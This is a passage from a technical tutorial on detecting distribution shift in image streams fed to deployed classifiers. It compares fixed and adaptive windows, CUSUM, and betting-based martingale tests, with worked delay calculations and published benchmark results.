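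Long windows can also miss a temporary shift. If rain affects 60 consecutive images with $d = 0.5$, the signal peaks at 3.5 in a window of 49, 3.0 in a window of 100 and 1.5 in a window of 400. The longest window would almost certainly miss the rain, although it has the most power against a shift that lasts.

### Separate windows

With separate windows, the monitor tests only when a window fills. The first window tested after the shift begins usually contains images from both before and after the shift. If that window still needs $u$ images when the shift begins, its signal is $ud/\sqrt{k}$. If this is below the threshold, the operator has to wait for another full window, and the delay is $u + k$ images.

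If the shift is equally likely to begin at any point in a window, $u$ averages $k/2$. The mixed window misses the shift with probability $h/(d\sqrt{k})$, and each miss costs $k$ images. The average delay is therefore

$$\frac{k}{2} + \frac{h\sqrt{k}}{d}$$

Separate windows can use a lower threshold because they make far fewer tests. To match the run lengths of the sliding windows in the table, they need thresholds of 2.8 to 2.9. Separate windows of 49, 100 and 400 images then take about 76, 108 and 312 images on average to detect the shift, compared with 49, 70 and 140 for sliding windows. The figures for separate windows allow for full windows that miss the shift by chance. Detection takes longer when the shift begins at a bad point in a window. If it begins halfway through a window of 100, that window reaches a signal of only 2.5 and will probably miss it, so the alarm comes after 150 images.

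Published detection rates often leave out windows that contain images from both before and after the shift begins. Almansour and Tonguz, for example, filled their non-overlapping windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs entirely with shifted images. In operation, a shift can begin partway through a window, so even a test that always detects a fully shifted window of 16 can take up to 31 images to detect the shift, 15 in the window where it begins and 16 in the next.

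If testing after every image takes too much compute, a builder can slide the window forward several images at a time. Testing after every tenth image adds about five images to the average delay, which matters little for a window of 100.

### Several window lengths at once

The shortest sufficient window depends on $d$, and the operator rarely knows in advance how strong the next shift will be. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, ran a moving window of 50 on simulated data. It quickly detected a change of one standard deviation but missed a change of 0.2, which can raise the signal to only 1.4 in a window that long. They note that a window long enough to detect the smaller change would have detected the larger one later. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed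 sensor networks* (2024) found the same trade-off in simulations of sensor networks, though the extra delay for large changes was slight. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) reports rapid detection of strong changes in simulated data with a window of only 10. With 10 images and $h = 3.5$, a test on one feature's mean would need an effect size of at least 1.1.

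The simplest solution is to run several windows in parallel and raise an alarm when the test statistic for any of them crosses its threshold. With three windows, a Bonferroni correction gives each one a third of the allowed false-alarm rate, which raises the threshold from 3.5 to about 3.8. The table gives the detection delay, measured in images, for each window alone and for all three together.

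| Effect size | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 56 | 112 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 112 | 224 | 61 |
| 0.25 | Unreliable | 224 | 448 | 243 |
| 0.125 | Unreliable | Unreliable | 896 | 973 |

The bank of windows takes about 9% longer to detect the shift than the best single window in each row, but choosing the wrong single window can quadruple the delay or miss the shift. The bank's extra delay should be somewhat smaller than this, because the windows share images and many of their false alarms coincide. The builder can account for this overlap by replaying normal images through the whole bank to set the thresholds.

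Doubling the window length each time covers every shift intensity with few windows, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. Some window is always long enough to detect the shift but less than twice the shortest sufficient length, so the delay is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the best possible at the same threshold. Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, prove that a test on windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has the same delay guarantee, up to a constant, as one that tries every length.

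Yu and colleagues' proven thresholds are very strict. The threshold that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5% is at least 9.9 standard deviations after 10,000 images. They recommend setting thresholds by simulation if normal data are available, because the variance is usually unknown. Their test also compares recent values with the stream's own past, so unlike a monitor with a stored reference set, it needs a long enough period without a shift before the change.

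For a single feature, Romano and colleagues' algorithm computes the exact maximum over all window lengths. It keeps only the starting points of the change that could still give the maximum. Processing the millionth value takes about as much work as evaluating 15 quadratic functions.

### Adaptive and exponential windows

ADWIN, a widely used method from 2007, adapts its window length to the data. The window grows while the data look stable. When the averages of an older and a newer part differ by more than a set bound, ADWIN drops the older part. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) groups ADWIN with methods that track a classifier's errors, which requires labels, but the same calculation works on an unlabelled confidence score. ADWIN follows one number at a time and detects only changes in the mean. Cobb and colleagues chose fixed windows instead because they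 keep the computation per step constant and make the average run length easier to control.

Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, extend the idea to MMD, with a method called MMDEW that works as follows:

1. Put each new image in a bucket of its own.
2. Compare the images on either side of every boundary between buckets, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of boundaries.
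3. If a comparison exceeds its threshold, report a change and discard the older buckets.
4. Merge any two buckets of equal size, and repeat until all sizes differ.

After 100 images, the buckets hold 64, 32 and 4 of them. Each bucket stores sums of kernel values, so merging two buckets mostly means adding numbers. To save memory, a large bucket keeps only a small random sample of its images to compare with later ones. The work per image then grows with the square of the logarithm of the stream's length.

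The merging can delay an alarm. After 128 images, a single bucket remains and there is nothing to compare. If a shift began at image 101 and no alarm has come by then, its first 28 images now count as part of the past. The threshold adds to the delay. For $m$ older and $n$ newer images and a Gaussian kernel, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

This holds for any distribution, so it is conservative. With 50 new images, a very long past and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.57, while even completely different images score at most about 1.4.

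Kalinke and colleagues tested MMDEW on six data sets, including CIFAR-10, MNIST and pictures of clothing. They sorted the data by class, so that each change replaced one class with another. When the allowed delay was the average distance between changes (6,000 to 7,000 pictures), MMDEW had the best balance between missed changes and false alarms on all six data sets. When the allowed delay was a quarter of that, it was best on four. Two competing methods responded faster but reported far too many changes. Kalinke and colleagues acknowledge that MMDEW tends to detect changes with some delay.

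Replacing every cat with a dog is a much stronger change than light fog, so these results provide little evidence about weak shifts. MMDEW keeps only the newer images after an alarm, so if the operator ignores the alarm, fogged images become the baseline for later tests.

### Gradual drift

Khan and Sadaoui distinguish gradual drift, in which old and new conditions alternate and the new ones become more frequent, from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate conditions. Foggy mornings that become more common are gradual drift, and a lens that clouds a little more each day is incremental drift. Both raise the window average slowly, so a test on the mean responds to them in much the same way.

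Suppose the mean rises by $g$ standard deviations per image. Once the drift has lasted longer than the window, the window average after $t$ images is $g(t - k/2)$, because the typical image in the window is $k/2$ images old. The signal reaches the threshold at

$$t = \frac{h}{g\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k}{2}$$

The first term decreases with window length and the second increases. The best window length is $k = (h/g)^{2/3}$, which gives a delay of $1.5k$.

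If the mean rises by 0.5 over 1,000 images and $h = 3.5$, the best window is about 370 images long and has a delay of about 550 images. A window of 400 is almost as good. A window of 100 takes 750 images, and one of 49 takes about 1,050, by which time the drift has ended. For a sudden shift to the same final level, the order was reversed. A bank of windows therefore helps when either the speed or the strength of a shift is uncertain.

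If the monitor keeps updating its reference set, the reference drifts too, which hides part of the shift. When the reference images are on average $L$ images older than those in the window, the difference between the two averages is only $gL$, however far the feature has moved. With $L = 500$ in the example, the difference stays at 0.25, which gives a window of 100 a signal of 2.5. If the same rise takes 10,000 images, the signal falls to 0.25, and the lens can fog completely without the drift triggering an alarm. The builder can keep a fixed reference set for slow faults and a recent one for sudden faults, and split the false-alarm budget between them.

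When drift is gradual, the operator may care more about how long detection takes after the classifier becomes unacceptably inaccurate than after the drift begins. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) slowly increased the noise in CIFAR-10 images given to a ResNet-32. Their monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step and tracked the average error since the start. That error passed the safe limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, roughly 2,600 images later. When only the labelled images were used, the alarm came at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

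### A comparison of two window lengths

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared window lengths directly, but on text rather than images. Its four classifiers judge whether a prompt is harmful. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared each classifier's latest scores with an equal number from the start of the stream.

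The windows held 100 or 200 prompts. Leong had also planned to test a 500-prompt window but dropped it because only 300 prompts followed the change. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. In the 315 pairs of runs with valid detections at both lengths, the shorter window detected the change 7.1 prompts sooner on average, with slightly more false alarms.

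The window of 200 took longer to detect the shift than the shorter window, but the difference was 15%, not the 41% predicted by the square-root rule. The thresholds may explain part of this gap. Leong set them on normal streams of at most 500 prompts, in which a window of 200 has fewer independent chances to exceed its threshold and so can use a lower one. The shifts were also strong enough for both windows to detect, so the experiment cannot show where the shorter one would fail. A separate simulation in the paper came closer to that point, with 12% of the prompts shifted. A window of 100 detected the change in only 55% of those streams, after 1,421 prompts on average.

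Leong also compared the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a betting test, which accumulates evidence from the whole stream. When both used the same 500 reference scores, the average delay was 27.5 prompts for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and 35.7 for the betting test. An earlier version of the paper reported that the betting test did better when only some prompts were shifted, but Leong withdrew that claim after finding that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had used only 100 reference scores. When 30% of the prompts were shifted, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams using 100 reference scores and in all 10 using 500.

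Both tests took longer to detect gradual shifts. As the transition lengthened from 50 to 200 prompts, the delay rose from 94 to 210 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and from 84 to 155 for the betting test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test again had the smaller reference set, so these figures do not show which test handles gradual shifts better.

The measured delay can depend as much on how a study measures it as on the test. Leong's MMD test had a delay of exactly 100 prompts in every run because the program tested only full windows that began at the change. Cobb and colleagues started their simulated changes with a window full of normal data, which is closer to what happens in operation. A sliding window's delay does not depend on how long the monitor ran before the shift, but the delay of the martingale detector in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) grows with the logarithm of that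 time.

### The delay in seconds

The time from the start of the shift to the alarm has three parts:

$$\text{time to alarm} = \frac{s}{r} + t_{\text{features}} + t_{\text{statistic}}$$

Here $s$ is the delay in images and $r$ is the number of images tested per second. With a sliding window, the monitor can compute each image's features on arrival, so only the time to compute the last image's features adds to the delay. If it waits for a separate window to fill before computing any features, the computing time for the whole window adds to the delay.

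The next table uses the sliding window of 100 with a delay of 70 images, and assumed times of 0.015 seconds to compute an image's features and 0.01 seconds to compute the statistic.

| Stream | Waiting for 70 images | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera trap, 3 animals a day | 2,016,000 s (23 days) | 0.025 s |
| Video, one frame kept every 10 seconds | 700 s | 0.025 s |
| Classifier, 10,000 images a day | 605 s | 0.025 s |
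| Factory camera, 50 separate items a second | 1.4 s | 0.025 s |

In the first three streams, a shorter window could cut the delay by minutes or days, while a faster statistic would make no noticeable difference. The factory camera, however, produces an image every 0.02 seconds, and the monitor takes 0.025 seconds to process each one, so a backlog builds up and the delay keeps growing. Testing only after every tenth image reduces the average processing time to 0.016 seconds per image and adds about 0.1 seconds to the delay. The monitor can test after every image if it reuses features the deployed classifier has already computed.

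Almansour and Tonguz left the waiting time out of their measurements because it depends on the application. They note that a fast-flying drone may have to process each image within milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, a 70-frame window takes 2.3 seconds to fill, or longer if not every frame counts as independent. A window test therefore cannot protect such a drone from an immediately dangerous fault.

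## Tests that accumulate evidence without a fixed window

A window of fixed length suits only some shift sizes. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, lets the data set the length. For a normally distributed feature and an expected shift of $d$, the monitor updates a running sum after each image's feature value $x_t$:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + d\left(x_t - \frac{d}{2}\right)\right)$$

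The added term is the logarithm of the ratio of the value's probability after the shift to its probability before it. It averages $-d^2/2$ on normal images and $+d^2/2$ on shifted ones. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, it restarts at zero, so the effective window is the images since the last restart.

With $d = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 7.5, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 25,000 images. By standard approximations, it detects a shift of 0.5 after about 56 images, as fast as the sliding window of 64. It needs about 21 images to detect a shift of 1 and about 260 to detect a shift of 0.25, which the window of 64 cannot detect reliably.

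This form of CUSUM requires the feature's distribution before and after the shift, and a builder rarely knows either. Betting tests also keep a running total, but instead of known distributions they use bets that are fair whatever the distribution is.

### Testing by betting

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$ and bets that the images have changed. Before each image arrives, the gambler fixes a rule $b_t$ that turns the image's score into a payoff. The payoff multiplies the wealth:

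$$M_t = M_{t-1}\, b_t(x_t), \qquad E_\infty[b_t(x_t) \mid \text{past images}] \le 1$$

The condition on the right means that the gambler's expected wealth does not grow as long as no shift has occurred. A wealth process that satisfies this condition is called a test martingale. The gambler can use past images in any way to choose the next bet without violating the condition.

Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's entire life:

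$$P_\infty(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the alarm threshold is 20. When every bet is fair, no stopping rule can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. If gamblers stopped on reaching 20 and more than one in 20 got there, their average wealth would exceed 1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.05. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every image without correcting for the number of checks.

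The bets can come from a classifier that guesses whether an image comes from the deployment or the reference set. In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained such a classifier as the images arrived. They scored each guess before training on that image, so no window has to be split between training and testing.

The monitor can bet on the classifier's guesses by tossing a coin to choose between the new image and an unused reference image, showing the classifier the chosen image, and staking part of its wealth at even odds that the guess will be right. Right-or-wrong guesses provide little evidence. Under light fog, the best possible accuracy is 56%, and at that accuracy the monitor would need about 420 guesses for its wealth to reach 20, even with the best stake of 12% of its wealth on each guess.

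### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale uses more of the information in each image by betting on its rank. The score is usually the entropy of the classifier's softmax outputs, which rises as the classifier becomes less certain. As in the conformal classifier test, every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed, but here the monitor ranks each new image among all the images so far. Let $p$ be the new image's rank minus a half, divided by the number of images. On clean images $p$ averages exactly 1/2, so this bet is fair:

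$$b_t = 1 + \eta\,(p - 1/2)$$

The stake $\eta$ can be anything from −2 to 2. A positive stake is a bet on rising entropy.

Suppose nine clean reference images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and then five foggy images arrive. The gambler expects fog to raise the entropy and keeps $\eta = 1$.

| Round | Entropy | Rank | $p$ | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 10th of 10 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
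| 2 | 0.75 | 8th of 11 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 4th of 12 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 13th of 13 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 12th of 14 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 2.62 |

The third image looks like a clean one, and the gambler loses a fifth of the wealth on it. If the wealth kept growing at the average rate of these five rounds, it would pass 20 after 16 images. In practice the gambler does not know which way the entropy will move, so the published tests learn $\eta$ with the online Newton step, which moves the stake after each image towards values that would have increased the wealth more.

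The fifth image shows the flaw in this design. Its entropy is higher than that of all nine reference images, but it ranks only 12th of 14 because the comparison now includes two earlier foggy images. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time contamination. In the paper's simulation, 100 reference values and 300 clean ones came before 2,000 values shifted by one standard deviation. The average $p$ jumped at the shift and then fell back towards 1/2. Calculation gives an average of 0.76 at the shift and 0.54 at the end, when shifted values make up five-sixths of the comparison. If the test does not raise an alarm early, it may never do so.

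### A fixed reference set with a penalty

Comparing every new image with the same $n$ reference images prevents contamination but makes the bets unfair. The reference images are only a sample, so clean images rank slightly too high or too low among them on average, and the gambler can learn to profit from this error. With 1,000 reference images and a sampling error of typical size, a well-chosen stake would reach a wealth of 20 after roughly 6,000 clean images, less than a day's worth at 10,000 images a day.

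Shaer and colleagues charge the gambler for this error. Let $\hat p$ be the share of reference images that score no higher than the new image. In their conditional conformal test martingale, the payoff is

$$b_t = 1 + \kappa\left(\eta\,(\hat p - 1/2) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right), \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling constant that keeps the payoff between 0 and 2. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true distribution lies within $\epsilon$ of the reference distribution everywhere. The penalty then cancels any profit from sampling error. For those reference sets, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Counting the unlucky sets too, the overall bound is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% if both levels are 5%.

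The penalty also makes the test miss weak shifts. At $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.136 for 100 reference images, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.021 for 4,000. With a constant stake, the test's wealth grows in the long run only if the shift moves the average of $\hat p$ by more than $\epsilon$. For a normally distributed score, the shift must exceed about 0.49 standard deviations with 100 reference images and 0.15 with 1,000.

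A second problem arises when the monitor runs for a long time before the shift. Every stake incurs the penalty on clean images, so the wealth shrinks and the gambler has to win it back after the shift. Shaer and colleagues reduce this loss by cancelling any stake smaller than 0.1. In their tests, detection was slower with no cut-off. It was also slower with a cut-off of 0.2, because the gambler then ignored the start of the shift.

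The cut-off does not remove the delay. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* simulates a shift of one standard deviation with 1,000 reference values. The conditional martingale took a median of 24 values to detect the shift when it was present from the start, and 216 when it came after 4,000 clean values. Most of the delay came from the learning rule, whose steps get smaller as data accumulate. After thousands of clean values, the stake therefore moves away from zero very slowly. Lost wealth explains little of the delay, because the median wealth had barely fallen by the time of the shift.

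### Restarting the gambler

The remedy in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* is to start a new gambler at every image, with no memory of the clean period. The paper treats each stake as an investment. A stake of 0.3 is equivalent to keeping 70% of the wealth in cash and putting 30% into an asset that always bets fully on rising scores. A second asset always bets fully on falling scores. Each new gambler follows a "universal portfolio", a method Thomas Cover published in 1991. It averages over all fixed splits between cash and the two assets, weighting each split by what it would have earned so far. The method has no learning rate, cut-off or warm-up period to tune.

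All the gamblers share the initial wealth of 1, so the total is still a test martingale. Those who have not yet started hold their shares as cash. After image $t$, this reserve is

$$c_t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(t+2)}$$

and the next gambler's share is the drop from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1}$. The shares add up to 1 and shrink only slightly faster than $1/t$. The gambler who starts after 8,000 clean images has about a millionth of the total and has to multiply it 19 million times to reach 20 alone. This is less hopeless than it sounds because wealth grows exponentially once the images have shifted. The required growth is 16.7 in natural logarithms, compared with 3.0 for a gambler who starts with everything. After 80,000 clean images it is 19.5.

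The strength of the shift, $\Delta$, is the distance between the average of $\hat p$ and 1/2 after the shift, minus the average penalty $\epsilon$. If $\Delta$ is positive and the shift begins after $t_0$ clean images, the expected delay is at most

$$\frac{20}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\ln\frac{40}{\Delta^2} + 9.6 + \ln(t_0+3) + 2\ln\ln(t_0+3)\right)$$

The bound is far too loose to predict a delay. Even for the largest possible $\Delta$, 0.5, it gives about 2,900 images after 8,000 clean ones, whereas the measured delays are mostly below 100. A builder can still use its scaling. Halving $\Delta$ roughly quadruples the delay, while the delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the clean period.

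Any test with a lifetime limit on false alarms must have this logarithmic growth in delay. If the limit is 5% and images 10,000 to 20,000 are divided into 100 blocks of 100, the blocks' false-alarm probabilities add up to at most 5%, so at least one block has a probability of 0.05% or less. To detect a shift that begins with that block before the block ends, the test needs strong enough evidence from 100 images to raise an alarm while keeping the false-alarm probability at or below 1 in 2,000. Between images 100,000 and 200,000 there are 1,000 such blocks, and the limit for at least one of them is 1 in 20,000. Each shifted image adds a fixed amount of evidence on average, so the delay has to grow with the logarithm of the time. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* proves this even for tests that are given both distributions exactly. CUSUM avoids this growth because its guarantee is an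 average run length, which allows every block the same false-alarm probability forever.

The exact calculation becomes slow and memory-intensive on a busy stream. For 12,000 images, the faster of two published algorithms took 43 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory, and a computer with 32 gigabytes could handle about 20,000 images. A stream of 10,000 images a day would reach that limit in two days, while a camera trap with three visits a day would take 18 years. For a fast stream, a builder could instead keep a running total for each of, say, 200 fixed stakes. After each image, the monitor multiplies every total by that stake's payoff and adds the next gambler's share, so the work per image is constant. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, since it allows any stake chosen before the image arrives, but the delay bound would hold only approximately.

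### Detection delays on ImageNet-C

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* compares three martingales on ImageNet-C: the conformal martingale with a growing reference set ("standard"), Shaer and colleagues' version ("conditional"), and the portfolio ("restarting"). The score was the entropy of a ViT-B/16 classifier. Each run had between 100 and 4,000 clean reference images, then up to 8,000 more clean images, then up to 2,000 images with one of 15 corruptions at severity 5, the highest. Ten random orderings per corruption gave 150 runs per setting, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The table gives the median number of corrupted images before the alarm.

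| Reference images | Clean images first | Restarting | Conditional | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.5 | 130.5 | 80.5 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 114.5 | 388 | 250.5 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 60.5 | 103.5 | 83.5 |
| 250 | 8,000 | 71.5 | 295.5 | 272 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 46.5 | 90 | 83 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 62 | 263.5 | 261 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 39.5 | 82.5 | 105 |
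| 4,000 | 8,000 | 43.5 | 229 | 229 |

With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the restarting portfolio needed 51 corrupted images to detect the shift, the conditional martingale 245 and the standard martingale 264. Within 100 corrupted images, the portfolio caught 82% of the shifts and the other two caught none. A gambler who knew both when the shift began and the best constant stake would have needed 8 images.

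After such a long clean period, the fixed reference set hardly helped. Only about 3% of the images in the standard martingale's comparison were corrupted by the time it raised its alarm, so contamination had little effect. Both older methods were slow to raise an alarm because they adjusted their stakes slowly.

When no clean images preceded the shift, the median detection delays with 1,000 reference images were 17, 67 and 75 images. Most of this gap comes from a warm-up period of about 50 images in which the two older methods place no bets. When 125 clean images came first, the warm-up ended before the shift began, and the conditional martingale was slightly faster than the portfolio, with a median of 28 images against 33.

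The standard martingale also did better when reference images were scarce. With 100 reference images and 8,000 clean images before each shift, it detected every shift, while the portfolio missed 8% and the conditional martingale missed 9%. Many of the missed shifts were changes in brightness, which moved the ranks by less than the penalty. The standard martingale has no penalty, and the clean images had enlarged its reference set.

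The kind of corruption mattered too. These are the medians for 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images first:

| Corruption | Restarting | Conditional | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 31 | 165 | 192.5 |
| Blur | 45 | 220.5 | 241 |
| Noise | 54.5 | 250 | 270 |
| Digital | 130.5 | 425.5 | 390.5 |

On 300 longer streams with no corruption, the portfolio raised one false alarm and the conditional martingale raised none. The standard martingale raised a false alarm in one of the ten orderings with 4,000 reference images, but ten orderings are too few to tell whether its false alarm rate was too high.

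The experiment covers only the most severe corruptions, with abrupt onsets and a single backbone. Shaer and colleagues' earlier ImageNet-C results do not fill these gaps, because they also use severity 5 and a ViT-Base. Milder corruption could take much longer to detect than these medians suggest, because the penalty removes a larger share of a weak signal. With 1,000 reference images, a shift that moves the average rank by 0.30 leaves $\Delta = 0.257$ after the penalty, and one that moves it by 0.10 leaves 0.057. By the $1/\Delta^2$ rule, the weaker shift would take about 20 times as many images to detect.

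### Exact odds instead of a penalty

The penalty guards against the worst plausible error in the reference distribution, which is wasteful when the reference set is small. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replaced it with the exact odds. The $n$ reference scores divide the scale into $n + 1$ gaps. If nothing has changed and $N_j$ of the previous $t - 1$ images landed in gap $j$, the probability that the next one lands there is

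$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

In the worked example, nine reference entropies make ten gaps, and the first image has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in each. Three of the five foggy images landed in the top gap, so the sixth has a 4 in 15 chance of landing there. A fair bet on the top gap now pays 3.75 times the stake instead of 10. The payout falls because the top gap may hold more of the clean images than the nine reference images suggest, which could explain the result without a shift. Because a bet at these odds is exactly fair, it needs no penalty.

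Kuang and Xia tested the method on small photographs from CIFAR-10-C, which has the same kinds of corruption, again at severity 5. The score was the entropy of a ResNet-20's output, and every image in the stream was corrupted from the start. The table gives the number of images after which each method had detected 80% of the shifts.

| Reference images | Exact odds | Standard | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
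| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference values, the gain was much smaller. Across nine simulated settings, some with a long clean period, using the exact odds reduced the number of observations needed by 10% to 23% compared with the conditional martingale. After a long clean period, restarting helps far more than removing the penalty. A weighted average of fair bets is also fair, so a builder could start a new rank martingale at every image and average them to get the benefits of both restarting and removing the penalty.

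Exact odds cannot make up for a small reference set. If the images have shifted from the start, an endless stream fully reveals the distribution of the new images but adds no information about the old ones. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a normally distributed score that shifts by $d$ and a reference set of $n$ images, no test that limits false alarms for every distribution can have power above $\Phi(d\sqrt{n} - z_\alpha)$. A test on the mean has this same power when the window has $n$ images and the reference set is unlimited. With 20 reference images and $d = 0.5$, the bound is 72%.

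Kuang and Xia's guarantee is also weaker in that it limits false alarms only on average over the reference sets a builder might have drawn, so an operator with an unlucky set can face a higher risk. Shaer and colleagues' guarantee holds for each reference set except a share $\delta$ of them. Kuang and Xia show that some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because a test that met the limit for every reference set and every distribution would detect shifts no more often than it raised false alarms.

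All the martingales described so far can miss a change in spread, because they bet on the average rank. If fog makes the model less certain about some images and more certain about others, the average rank can stay at 1/2. Kuang and Xia run a second martingale that bets on how far the ranks lie from the middle, and average the two wealths. The average is always at least half the larger wealth. In simulations where the standard deviation rose by half and the mean stayed the same, tests on the average rank almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 observations, while the combined test almost always did.

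### Learning what to bet on

All these rank tests need a score that someone chose in advance, and a shift that leaves the entropy alone will escape them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler learn the score as well. Before each image, the monitor does the following:

1. Estimate the point in the stream where the images most likely changed.
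2. Train a classifier to tell the images after that point from those before it. Its output becomes the score for the next image.
3. When the next image arrives, subtract the average score of a separate calibration set of normal images from its score. The difference, $r_t$, is the return on the bet.

A new gambler with a full unit of wealth starts at every image. Adding up all their wealth gives the Shiryaev-Roberts version of the test, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM. With a constant stake $\lambda$, the sum is easy to update:

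$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

Such a process is called an e-detector. Because new money enters with every image, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. But fair bets do not increase the total on average, so after $t$ clean images the expected total is at most $t$. Likewise, the expected total at a false alarm is at most the average number of images seen by then. Since the total must reach $1/\alpha$ to raise an alarm, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ images.

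The two guarantees lead to different detection delays. At 10,000 images a day, one false alarm a month means a threshold of 300,000 for an e-detector. A gambler who starts when the shift begins must multiply the stake by 300,000, a logarithmic growth of 12.6, however late the shift comes. With the restarting portfolio at $\alpha = 0.05$, a gambler who starts after a month of clean images needs a logarithmic growth of 21. At equal growth rates, detection therefore takes about two-thirds longer with the portfolio, but the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life stays at 5%.

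Zhou and colleagues tested their method on bird photographs, with only 30 for calibration. The share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one stream, and the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in another. One version of the method learned from image embeddings, and another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bird has a yellow beak. An average of the two detected both shifts faster than either version alone, and faster than every monitor with a fixed score except one given the answer in advance. On the yellow-bill stream, a fixed score built from a description of the actual change did about as well as learning from embeddings alone, so learning helps most when nobody can guess what will change.

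The average run length is guaranteed only in the limit of a large calibration set. Thirty images controlled it adequately in these experiments, but if the betting test settled on a feature for which those images were unrepresentative, it could accumulate evidence of shift on clean images. Anyone building a system that should raise only one false alarm a month should first run the test on a long recording of normal data.

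### When to keep the fixed window

A fixed window usually detects a shift faster when the builder knows roughly how strong the shift will be. In the simulation with a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 clean values, the restarting portfolio took a median of 54 values to detect it. A test on the mean of a sliding window of 36 values, with a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations in either direction, would take about 27, with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm in the clean period. But over a year at 10,000 images a day, that test would raise about eight false alarms. In Leong's experiment on text classifiers, a windowed Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was also faster than a betting test with the same reference scores.

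Windowed tests also have the advantage when no single score captures the shift. MMD on a window can compare whole embeddings and detect changes in how features vary together, whereas the rank martingales reduce each image to one number. An e-detector can learn from embeddings, but it has to train a classifier as the stream runs.

Correlated images are another reason to prefer a window. Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ assumes that the bets stay fair given the past. A minute of video showing one difficult scene breaks that assumption, because each frame is partly predictable from the one before. The builder can account for this correlation in a windowed test by replaying normal recordings in their original order to set the threshold. Setting a martingale's threshold this way would lose the lifetime guarantee that justifies its longer delay.

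## Choosing the network and layer that supply the features

A test can detect a change only if the change alters the features it uses, which is why Kübler and colleagues' tests on softmax outputs failed to detect faint noise that their tests on raw pixels usually detected. The builder has to choose both a network and which of its layers to read. Using the deployed classifier requires the least extra computation, but the features of a second network run alongside it sometimes reveal shifts that the classifier's features do not.

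### What the features leave out

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. If $\phi(x)$ has the same distribution before and after a shift, then the power of any test on those features equals its false-alarm rate, however long the window is.

A classifier's last layer can discard much of the information in the embedding. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix with one row per class to get a score for each class, and the softmax outputs depend only on the differences between these scores. With $C$ classes, $C - 1$ of these differences are independent. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so in a 1,000-class model the embedding can change in at least 1,049 independent directions without affecting any softmax output. In a two-class model, such as one that detects pneumonia in X-rays, there are at least 2,047 such directions.

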